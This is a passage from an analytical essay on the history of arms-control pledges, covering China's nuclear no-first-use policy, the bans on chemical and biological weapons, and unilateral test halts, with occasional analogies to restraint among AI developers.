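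Silos are harder to interpret. Satellites can find them, so an enemy can target them. A state that puts missiles in silos may expect to lose some, or it may plan to launch them before the enemy's warheads land. The second plan, called launch on warning, or "early warning counterstrike" in Chinese military writing, requires satellites and radars that can detect an attack within minutes.

A state that launches nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, before impact, keeps its no-first-use pledge if the warning is correct, because the enemy has already fired nuclear weapons. But if the warning is false, or the incoming missiles carry conventional explosives, the state will start a nuclear war while believing it is keeping its promise. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Emma Cheng, 2025) cites an estimate by Hans Kristensen that a launch-on-warning posture would leave China's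 leaders only a couple of minutes to decide.

AI companies' computing power is similarly ambiguous, since a company that has promised to slow down could use a new data centre to serve customers, do safety research or race.

### Whether to believe China now

China's arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020, when the Pentagon estimated it in the low 200s of warheads. Kristensen and colleagues, as quoted in Breaking Defense (2025), estimate that China now has about 620 warheads, compared with about 3,700 for the United States and 4,300 for Russia. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 350 new silos, most of them in three desert fields.

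The Chinese government has not explained this expansion. In *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its State Council Information Office repeated the pledge and said that China kept its forces at the minimum its security required and was improving its early warning and "rapid response". China's report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in April 2026 said that its forces kept a "moderate level of alert" in normal times, would move to a higher alert under a nuclear threat, and would strike back after a nuclear attack on the country.

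Most of China's warheads still appear to be in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 might be on missiles in January, or between 5 and 6 percent of the total. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figure for 2024 was about 24. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies, though they may have missed it. It is not known whether any missiles in the silos carry warheads.

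China is also practising fast launches. The same Pentagon report, described in Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026), revealed that China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion that learned it would be hit in five minutes launched its missiles on the spot instead of trying to escape. The published account did not specify whether the unit's role was nuclear or conventional.

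Cheng looked for five signs that China was abandoning its no-first-use pledge. She found evidence of two: more warheads on missiles and a higher state of alert. She did not find exercises that rehearse striking first, official statements that omit the pledge, or growing support in Chinese writing for dropping it. Chinese missile exercises generally assume that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and some include radioactive contamination. Cheng concluded that China could have made the two changes to retaliate faster and more reliably.

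China caused a false alarm when it left its no-first-use pledge out of a 2013 defence white paper. Some Western analysts thought it might be changing its policy, but Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, replied that the paper had a different format from earlier ones, and the pledge returned in later papers. Governments that rely on exact wording can mistake an editing decision for a change of policy. But because China now knows how closely others read these papers, a future omission would be stronger evidence of a change.

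American officials have been more sceptical. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2021 that he could drive a truck through China's policy. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that the new missiles gave China a "de facto first-strike capability". Kristensen answered that one could say the same of any nuclear state. Richard and Kendall were reasoning mainly from what China could do. A larger force gives China more ways to break its pledge, but it also makes China less afraid of losing its weapons to a surprise attack, which reduces the pressure to use them early.

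Statements by Chinese officers and officials about extreme cases give better grounds for doubt. Some officials have said privately that China could use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. A Chinese military textbook from 2004 lists situations that might justify "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", including invasion, threats to the regime and conventional attacks on nuclear plants or major cities. It recommends making nuclear threats in these situations while still upholding the pledge. The researcher Gregory Kulacki suggests that the passage may be a bluff to deter conventional attacks.

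China's no-first-use pledge also has critics within the country. The South China Morning Post reported that Sha Zukang, a former disarmament ambassador, has called for a review of it. Others argue that it would leave China passive in a war over Taiwan. Supporters reply that the United States would keep its nuclear superiority even if China dropped the pledge, and that NATO still expanded after Russia dropped its own pledge in 1993. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general, describes the critics as a minority.

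The Pentagon thinks China would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule, and Cheng thinks an existential threat could lead China to consider it. Song Minghang, a Chinese master's student whom she cites, argues that a no-first-use pledge can never be fully credible because any state would abandon it to survive. American planners can therefore give China's pledge considerable weight when they judge the risk of a sudden attack, but much less when they consider a war that China is losing.

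### Why the United States has declined

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. During the Cold War it relied on the threat of nuclear use to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies. In 1982 four former American officials, including former Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, urged NATO to strengthen its conventional forces so that it could adopt no first use. Four prominent West Germans replied that the policy would make a conventional war more likely, and such a war would have been fought largely in their country.

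Allies have made much the same argument since then. The United States promises to defend more than 30 countries, partly with nuclear weapons. An ally that faces a stronger neighbour may want that neighbour to fear a nuclear response to a conventional invasion. Barack Obama considered a no-first-use pledge in 2016 but decided against it after allies and members of his cabinet objected. According to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), NATO states also argued at the 2026 treaty conference that countries such as Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands go without nuclear weapons because of the American guarantee, so weakening it could lead some allies to build their own.

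The American government also wants to deter attacks with chemical, biological and other non-nuclear weapons. Joe Biden had favoured a declaration that nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer nuclear attacks. But in its 2022 policy review, his administration rejected both that declaration and a no-first-use pledge, on the grounds that rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do damage on a strategic scale.

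Critics of this policy doubt that the threat of first use adds much protection. If an American president used nuclear weapons against China or Russia to save an ally, the country attacked could respond with a nuclear attack on American cities, so both may doubt that a president would do it. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister quoted in Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026), argues that the threat is also dangerous in a crisis, because a state that fears a first strike may put its forces on hair-trigger alert or attack early because it has misread its rival. The United States could respond to chemical or biological weapons with very powerful conventional forces.

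These replies are stronger for the United States, with its large conventional forces, than for a state that expects to lose a conventional war. They also do not fully answer the concerns of allies, whose decisions depend on how safe they feel. If an American pledge led South Korea or Poland to build nuclear weapons, more states could start a nuclear war, even if the United States kept its word.

A pledge can also be worth less to the state that makes it if an adversary doesn't believe it. If China expected the United States to break a no-first-use pledge in an emergency, it would keep preparing for an American first strike. An ally that took the pledge seriously would feel less secure, so the United States could lose some of its allies' trust without gaining any restraint from China.

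### China's proposed treaty and the 2026 conference

China first sent a draft treaty on mutual no first use to the United States, Russia, Britain and France in January 1994. These are the only other states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. China proposed a treaty again in July 2024 in the *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2024). Each of the five states would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against any of the others. The treaty would have no end date, and no state could attach reservations to it. China would also accept a joint political statement instead of a treaty.

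China's outline contains no way to check compliance and sets no limits on where states keep warheads or how quickly they can launch them. Any party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause but requires three months' notice. The outline specifies no notice period, so a state about to break its promise could withdraw first. India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel would remain outside the agreement.

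China also has little to offer in exchange. It has already promised not to strike first, so the other four can benefit from that promise without signing a treaty, provided they believe it. Any that doubt it would have little reason to believe a treaty that added no inspections. A state that makes an unconditional pledge gives up the chance to trade it for something, unless it can add a new concession, such as letting others verify that its warheads are in storage.

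No first use made some progress at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The 117 members of the Non-Aligned Movement that belong to the treaty supported it as an interim step toward disarmament. Some of the other nuclear states had objected that China's secrecy and military expansion made its pledge unconvincing. The conference president's first draft, on 6 May, partly addressed this objection by calling on all nuclear states to promise no first use and to adjust their doctrines and forces to match.

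A revised draft a week later kept an appeal for no first use. The United States and Russia opposed it, while China was open to changing the wording, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. The drafters then removed or weakened the passage, along with many others on disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

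The conference ended on 22 May without adopting any document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. Most of the language on no first use had already been removed from the text, so the collapse did not determine its outcome. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that all five nuclear states, including China, had worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The next review conference is in 2031.

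### Eighty years without nuclear use

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, including states that never pledged no first use, so it is hard to credit the pledges for this record. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, against opponents that could not have retaliated with their own. Russia has not used them in Ukraine, decades after dropping its pledge. Fear of retaliation, moral revulsion and a lack of suitable targets could each explain this restraint even without a pledge.

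A long period without nuclear first use is only weak evidence that a single pledge works. Suppose that a nuclear state without a pledge has a 1 percent chance each year of using its weapons first, and that a pledge either halves this chance or has no effect. A state with a pledge would then have a 74 percent chance of going 60 years without first use if the pledge worked, and a 55 percent chance if it did not. Someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should therefore raise their confidence that the pledge works from 50 to only about 57 percent after 60 years without first use. If the starting risk were lower, the evidence would be even weaker.

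The states that made pledges were also unlikely to need first use at the time. China's arsenal was too small for a useful first strike, while the Soviet Union and India had stronger conventional forces than the rivals they most expected to fight. These states may therefore have made pledges and refrained from using nuclear weapons for the same reason.

The best evidence on whether these pledges restrain states would come from a war in which a state with a pledge had a strong military reason to use nuclear weapons first, together with records of why its leaders did not. No such case is publicly known. Russia is the only state whose pledge became a much greater military disadvantage, when its conventional forces declined in the early 1990s, and it withdrew the pledge before any war tested it.

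## The record of chemical and biological weapons bans

The Second World War tested governments' promise not to use poison gas first. Governments later replaced that promise with a complete ban on chemical weapons. They also banned biological weapons, after the United States gave up its own without asking for anything in return.

### The Geneva Protocol as a reciprocal promise

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but lets states make and store them. Two earlier attempts to ban gas had failed. *Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, recounts that the Hague Declaration of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, but only in wars between its members, and that it lapsed if a non-member joined the fighting. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, and both sides used gas for the rest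 of the First World War. In 1922 five powers signed a treaty in Washington that banned gas outright. All five had to ratify it, but France refused because it disliked the rules on submarines, so the ban never took effect.

The Geneva Protocol could take effect before every state had joined. In *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), Zanders describes it as a contract whose members agreed to be bound "as between themselves". A member had no obligation under it to a state that had not joined, and could reply with gas if another member used gas first. France, Britain, the Soviet Union and others made this explicit in reservations declaring that the ban would cease to bind them toward a state that broke it or whose allies did. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Geneva Protocol* concludes that this made the treaty a no-first-use agreement. Unlike China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first,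 it protected only states that had made the same promise.

The Protocol has no inspectors and does not cover civil wars. Because retaliation remained legal, members had a reason to keep gas, and a stock kept for retaliation could also be used to attack first. For the stock to deter an attack, enemies had to know about it. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that his country was "fully prepared" to answer gas in kind. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet leaders thought this a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

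### Who used gas and who did not

| Conflict | Could the other side reply in kind? | Did the Protocol bind both? | Did the first country use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan against China, 1937–45 | Hardly | No, Japan had not ratified it | Yes |
| Germany against Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States against Japan, 1941–45 | Hardly, by 1944 | No, neither had ratified it | No |

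Germany's restraint applied only to combat. It also murdered Jews and others with gas in its extermination camps, and they could not retaliate either.

Fear of retaliation explains much of this pattern. When the war began, Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, and each prepared in case the other broke its word. In 1942 Winston Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and Franklin Roosevelt made a similar threat to Japan on China's behalf. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of a history by Marion Girard Dorsey, reports that the Western Allies always treated enemy use of gas as the trigger for their own. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro writes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (2000) that fear of Allied retaliation influenced at least the German armed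 forces. Shortages of raw materials and early victories with conventional weapons gave Germany further reasons to neglect gas.

Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for American restraint toward Japan. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands, and that the United States had no retaliation to fear. Britain and Germany, by contrast, bombed cities even though they had good reason to fear retaliation.

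### Why accidents did not start a gas war

In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), Legro looks to the armed forces to explain why some limits on weapons held and others didn't. In 1939 governments wanted to limit the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships, as well as the use of chemical weapons. The limits on bombing and submarine attacks soon collapsed, partly because of accidents. Legro argues that armed services seized on such accidents when they favoured the weapon involved, and played the accidents down when they didn't. Britain's air force had built itself around bombing, and the German navy considered attacks on trade central to its work.

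Gas had few such friends. British army officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it, and air force commanders did not want it to displace explosives. German generals planned fast armoured advances, and gas equipment and casualties would have clogged their supply lines. Commanders on both sides therefore let several possible pretexts pass:

- Poland, 1939: Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło, killing some German soldiers. German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
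- Soviet Union, 1941: German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The army conceded only that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb.
- Bari, Italy, 1943: German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, and the gas killed both troops and civilians. The Allies tried to conceal the disaster.
- Anzio, Italy: A German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and gas drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that this was an accident, and the German believed him.

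These commanders behaved more like the generous strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than like tit-for-tat. But they also had motives other than dislike of gas. Halder apparently worried that publicity could start a gas war. In 1942 British commanders kept quiet about Japanese gas attacks in China because they thought India was vulnerable. Legro replies that they still refused to accept evidence of such attacks in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. But Britain was then fighting in France, and may not have wanted to bring gas into the war anywhere.

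### A norm that protected some countries

Price and Tannenwald argue that soldiers and governments put gas in a separate category from other terrible weapons because of a moral norm that owed much to chance. Delegates accepted the 1899 ban on gas shells because nobody had yet built any and the ban seemed unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, which frightened the public into supporting a ban. The resulting stigma kept armies from adopting gas as an ordinary weapon, which helps explain why they were poorly prepared to use it in 1939.

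A military historian's blog post, ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), offers a simpler explanation: modern armies don't use chemical weapons because the weapons don't work well with modern tactics. But Price and Tannenwald found that military staffs had judged gas useful on many occasions.

The norm did little to protect countries that Europeans regarded as uncivilised. Italy defended itself by claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. The League of Nations had imposed limited sanctions over the invasion, excluding oil, and lifted them in 1936 after Italy had won. Many soldiers also understood the norm as reciprocal. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, in which 24 percent favoured using gas against Japan first and another 67 percent favoured using it in retaliation.

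Fear of retaliation best explains which countries suffered gas attacks, and military reluctance helps explain why accidental uses did not escalate. The norm made both more effective by giving everyone the same simple limit. An army could tell whether its enemy had used gas, but the two sides could disagree about whether bombing was "excessive." An AI company would similarly struggle to match a rival's restraint if the two disagreed about what counted as racing.

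### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in all circumstances, including retaliation, and limited American work on them to defence. The following February he extended this policy to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The promise did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. On chemical weapons, Nixon reaffirmed only that the United States would not use them first, and the country kept its stockpile for retaliation.

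Nixon's advisers thought the United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States could therefore gain from renunciation even if its main rival did not do the same.

The government backed the announcement with actions that were hard to reverse. It destroyed its stocks in front of journalists and began converting its laboratories to cancer research. Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union opposed separating biological from chemical weapons until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States.

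The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, once 22 states, including the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, had ratified it. It bans the development, production and storage of biological weapons. Each member must obey it whatever other states do, though a member can withdraw with three months' notice. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

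### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was already breaking the convention when it signed. Zilinskas dates its decision to build a much larger biological weapons programme to between 1969 and 1971. The existing programme had produced so little in the late 1960s that military leaders considered ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, argued that new genetic engineering techniques could produce more powerful weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, supported him.

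The new programme disguised much of its work as civilian science. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which operated under the cover of bodies such as the Academy of Sciences, the health ministry and a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat.

American openness did not persuade the Soviet side. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister and three other officials visited former American weapons laboratories, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. At compulsory briefings, the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, usually claiming that the work had moved to universities and private companies. Tours of empty military laboratories could not disprove this. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence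 must have known the truth but may not have passed it on. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, has argued that the United States also undermined its own signal by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret programme.

Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, which suggests that this false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But some of the programme's supporters had reasons that did not depend on the belief. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Communist Party would not fund ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. Several scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he saw the weapons work merely as a way to gain political power and direct funding to scientists he favoured. Military planners also habitually copied American technology.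 The documents that could show which motive mattered most are still secret, and the scientists who have talked did not take part in the highest-level decisions.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention and ordered it to stop. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again claimed that it was purely defensive.

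### What the United States gained and lost by acting first

The US renunciation of biological weapons helped produce a treaty that now has 189 members, and it rid the United States of weapons it thought it did not need. It may also have strengthened the Soviet officials who considered biological weapons useless, though they lost the argument. But for about two decades the Soviet Union was the only superpower with a large biological arsenal, and Zilinskas judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack. The United States also gave up weapons it could have traded for inspections.

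A reciprocal offer would probably not have done better, because the lack of inspections did more harm than the lack of a condition. Soviet leaders consistently resisted intrusive inspections in this period. If the United States had promised to stop only while the Soviet Union did, it could have resumed its own programme once it discovered the breach, but without inspections that discovery took about 17 years. Keeping the American laboratories open in the meantime would have given the KGB's story some truth.

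Nuclear weapons were the United States' main protection, because they limited what it could lose by holding back alone. This low exposure is one of the conditions for cooperation that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified for AI developers. An AI company that pauses while a rival secretly continues may have no comparable protection.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. The convention still has no inspectorate, though in September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

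### From chemical retaliation to a verified ban

The United States and the Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, officially for retaliation. In June 1990 they agreed to stop making them and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, with inspections. The accord never came into force, but the two largest owners had committed to destroying most of their stocks while countries were still negotiating a wider treaty.

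The United States had also wanted to keep 2 percent of its stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons joined that treaty. In May 1991, after the Gulf War had shown how little American forces needed gas, President George H. W. Bush dropped this demand and promised to give up chemical weapons even for retaliation. The commitment was unconditional, but its starting point was reciprocal. It would take effect only when the treaty did, so the United States would not have to disarm before others had accepted the same rules.

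The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th state ratified it. That made it a threshold pledge, but no single country could block it the way France had blocked the Washington treaty.

| | Geneva Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1928 | 1975 | 1997 |
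| Members | 146 | 189 | 193 |
| Bans production and storage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Still binds a member after another breaks it | No, under the original terms | Yes | Yes |
| Routine inspections | No | No | Yes |

Members of the chemical convention must declare their stocks and production plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, seal the stores and watch the weapons being destroyed. They also inspect civilian chemical plants. A member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though none had done so by 2025. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, so countries that stay out lose some trade. Zanders notes that most states have also withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, since a right to retaliate with banned weapons would contradict the newer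 treaties.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, including nearly 40,000 tonnes in Russia and nearly 28,000 in the United States. Both countries missed the original 2007 deadline for destroying their stockpiles and an extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eliminating the world's last declared stockpile. Neither country used the other's delay as a reason to stop, probably in part because inspectors could confirm that both were still destroying weapons.

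### How governments answered breaches

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in March 1988. United Nations investigators confirmed attacks on Iranian troops, but the Security Council only condemned them, because several powerful members preferred Iraq to Iran. Iran had a legal right to retaliate in kind but no stockpile when the attacks began. Later responses mostly addressed future breaches. In 1987 the United Nations created a standing procedure for investigating alleged attacks, and in January 1989 a conference in Paris reaffirmed the Protocol. Inspectors destroyed Iraq's weapons only after it lost the Gulf War.

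Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of the war. When it did, it still endorsed the general ban, while its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they lived on "a civilized continent". In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that when governments deny using chemical weapons, they help confirm that using them is abnormal. Such denials may strengthen the norm over time, but they did not protect the people at Halabja.

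Syria's government killed at least hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, points out that the attack moved the United States toward action when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Facing American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some weapons and used sarin and chlorine again. In 2017, Russia used its veto to end the investigation assigning blame for the attacks. The United States bombed Syrian targets that year, and did so again in 2018 with Britain and France. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Its successor promised to cooperate, and in 2025 inspectors began work on sites that the OPCW thought could number more than 100.

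Russia has faced a weaker response. After a nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Western and allied governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and the convention's members added that family of nerve agents to their list of controlled chemicals. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Putin had authorised the attack. In February 2026 five European governments said that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived a nerve agent poisoning in 2020, had died in prison in 2024 from a frog toxin. Russia denies responsibility for these poisonings.

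The OPCW found riot-control gas in samples from the front line in Ukraine three times between November 2024 and June 2025. The convention forbids this gas as a weapon of war. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russia was also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks. Western governments have imposed sanctions, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council in 2023.

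Under the original terms of the Geneva Protocol, a proven Russian gas attack would have entitled Ukraine to reply with gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still prohibit Ukraine from doing so, because one country's breach does not legally release the others. But punishment depends on what other governments are willing to do. They threatened Syria with force, but have responded to nuclear-armed Russia by expelling diplomats, imposing sanctions and voting against it.

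### Why AI is harder to ban in this way

Inspectors could weigh chemical agents, seal them in bunkers and watch them burn. But anyone with access to an AI model's weights can copy them quickly, so deleting one copy is little evidence that the model is gone. Inspectors can count the specialised chips that train models, but the same chips are also used for permitted work. In this respect, AI laboratories are less like chemical weapons stockpiles than like the Soviet biological institutes, where secret weapons work and ordinary science could take place in the same building.

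The superpowers also gave up weapons that their own generals considered inferior to nuclear arms. Many AI developers and governments think that advanced AI could decide economic and military competition, so they have much more to lose by holding back. And a gas attack leaves casualties and chemical traces that investigators can test, while a company that breaks a promise to slow down may leave no visible sign until it releases the model.

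## Unilateral arms restraint offered in hope of a reply

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without asking anything of the Soviet Union. Other leaders have taken a first step alone and invited a rival to reciprocate, planning to go further if it did and sometimes to reverse the step if it did not. Such an offer falls between an unconditional commitment and a reciprocal one, because only the later steps depend on what the rival does.

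### Osgood's method

The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a detailed version of this idea in the early 1960s and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. In an arms race, each side's small steps provoke the other into further ones. Osgood wanted to run the same process in reverse. The ten rules that Osgood (1983) gives in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* amount to this procedure:

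1. Keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack.
2. Announce a general policy of reducing tension, and do not mix it with threats.
3. Announce a small first step in advance, choosing one that the rival can easily check.
4. Invite a reply but leave its form open, because a precise request sounds like a demand.
5. Take the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing.
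6. If the rival replies in good faith, take a larger step. If not, keep taking steps of about the same size for a considerable time, in different fields and regions so that no single defence becomes weak.

Under Osgood's rules, a state carries out each step it has announced whatever the other side does, and only the size of the next step depends on the other side's response. If the other side built up its arms, the state would continue making small concessions, whereas tit-for-tat would have it build up its own arms in return.

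Small steps make it easier to keep waiting for a reply. In the two-company prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, holding back alone for two periods reduces a company's total discounted payoff by 1.9. A step that gives up a tenth as much per period reduces it by only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, even if the company repeats the step forever without a reply.

But a state that plans to cheat can also take small steps at little risk, so they reveal little about its intentions. Osgood relied on later, larger steps to build trust. Bidgood, an arms control researcher, cites Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the method ensures that a rival who proves trustworthy in small matters will stay so as the stakes rise. Osgood acknowledged that most trials of GRIT had been in psychology laboratories, and that governments had mostly made isolated gestures.

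### The test halt of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one, as McDonnell (2023) points out in *Working with the Adversary*. President Dwight Eisenhower complained that the Soviet promise came in bold headlines, with small type allowing new tests if the American series went ahead. He held the American series anyway, and enlarged it in case he later decided to stop testing.

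That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to discuss how to detect tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists concluded 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries then hurried to test before that date. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October. It carried out two more in the first days of November, after the American deadline, but Eisenhower overlooked them.

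The halt lasted nearly three years, but the talks on a permanent ban soon became difficult. Data from the last American tests suggested that underground explosions of up to 20 kilotons might escape detection. Burr and Montford note that this fear was mistaken, but it led the United States to demand more inspections on Soviet territory than the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept. American officials increasingly focused on making sure the Soviet Union got the blame if the talks failed.

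The American promise expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower then declared the United States free to test, though it did not resume testing. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies thought secret Soviet tests unlikely, because being caught would badly embarrass the Soviet Union. Some of President John F. Kennedy's advisers still worried that the longer the halt lasted, the more the Soviet Union could gain by cheating.

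The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a weapon two days later. The United States followed on 15 September with a series that had little scientific value because its laboratories had put it together in a hurry. The Soviet Union could prepare in advance because it was the side that ended the halt.

### Kennedy's offer of 1963

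On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States gave up little, because it could still test underground. Five days later Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

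Osgood considered this the one serious trial of his method, but Kennedy may not have been following it. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, did not hear of GRIT until many years later and said that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech.

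The treaty also had causes other than the speech. The United States had proposed a similar partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had been exchanging secret messages. A partial ban avoided the dispute over inspectors because countries could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. Averell Harriman, Kennedy's negotiator in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China.

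The thaw stalled that autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that the Soviet Union had begun offering steps of its own, so the United States had to match them or spoil the new mood. West Germany was objecting and an election year was approaching. By inviting replies, the American government had given up some control over how far and how fast it had to go.

### Gorbachev's halt of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised not to test until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. President Ronald Reagan's administration refused. It said that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, as it had in 1958, and that the United States needed to test its existing weapons and develop new ones.

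Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing several times while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. In December 1986 he warned that the first American test of the new year would end it. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February, almost 19 months after it had stopped.

Gorbachev did get some response from Americans outside the administration. In 1986 a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismographs near the main Soviet test site. The House of Representatives voted that August to stop funding most American tests if the Soviet Union also refrained, but Congress dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in October.

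### The warhead withdrawals of 1991

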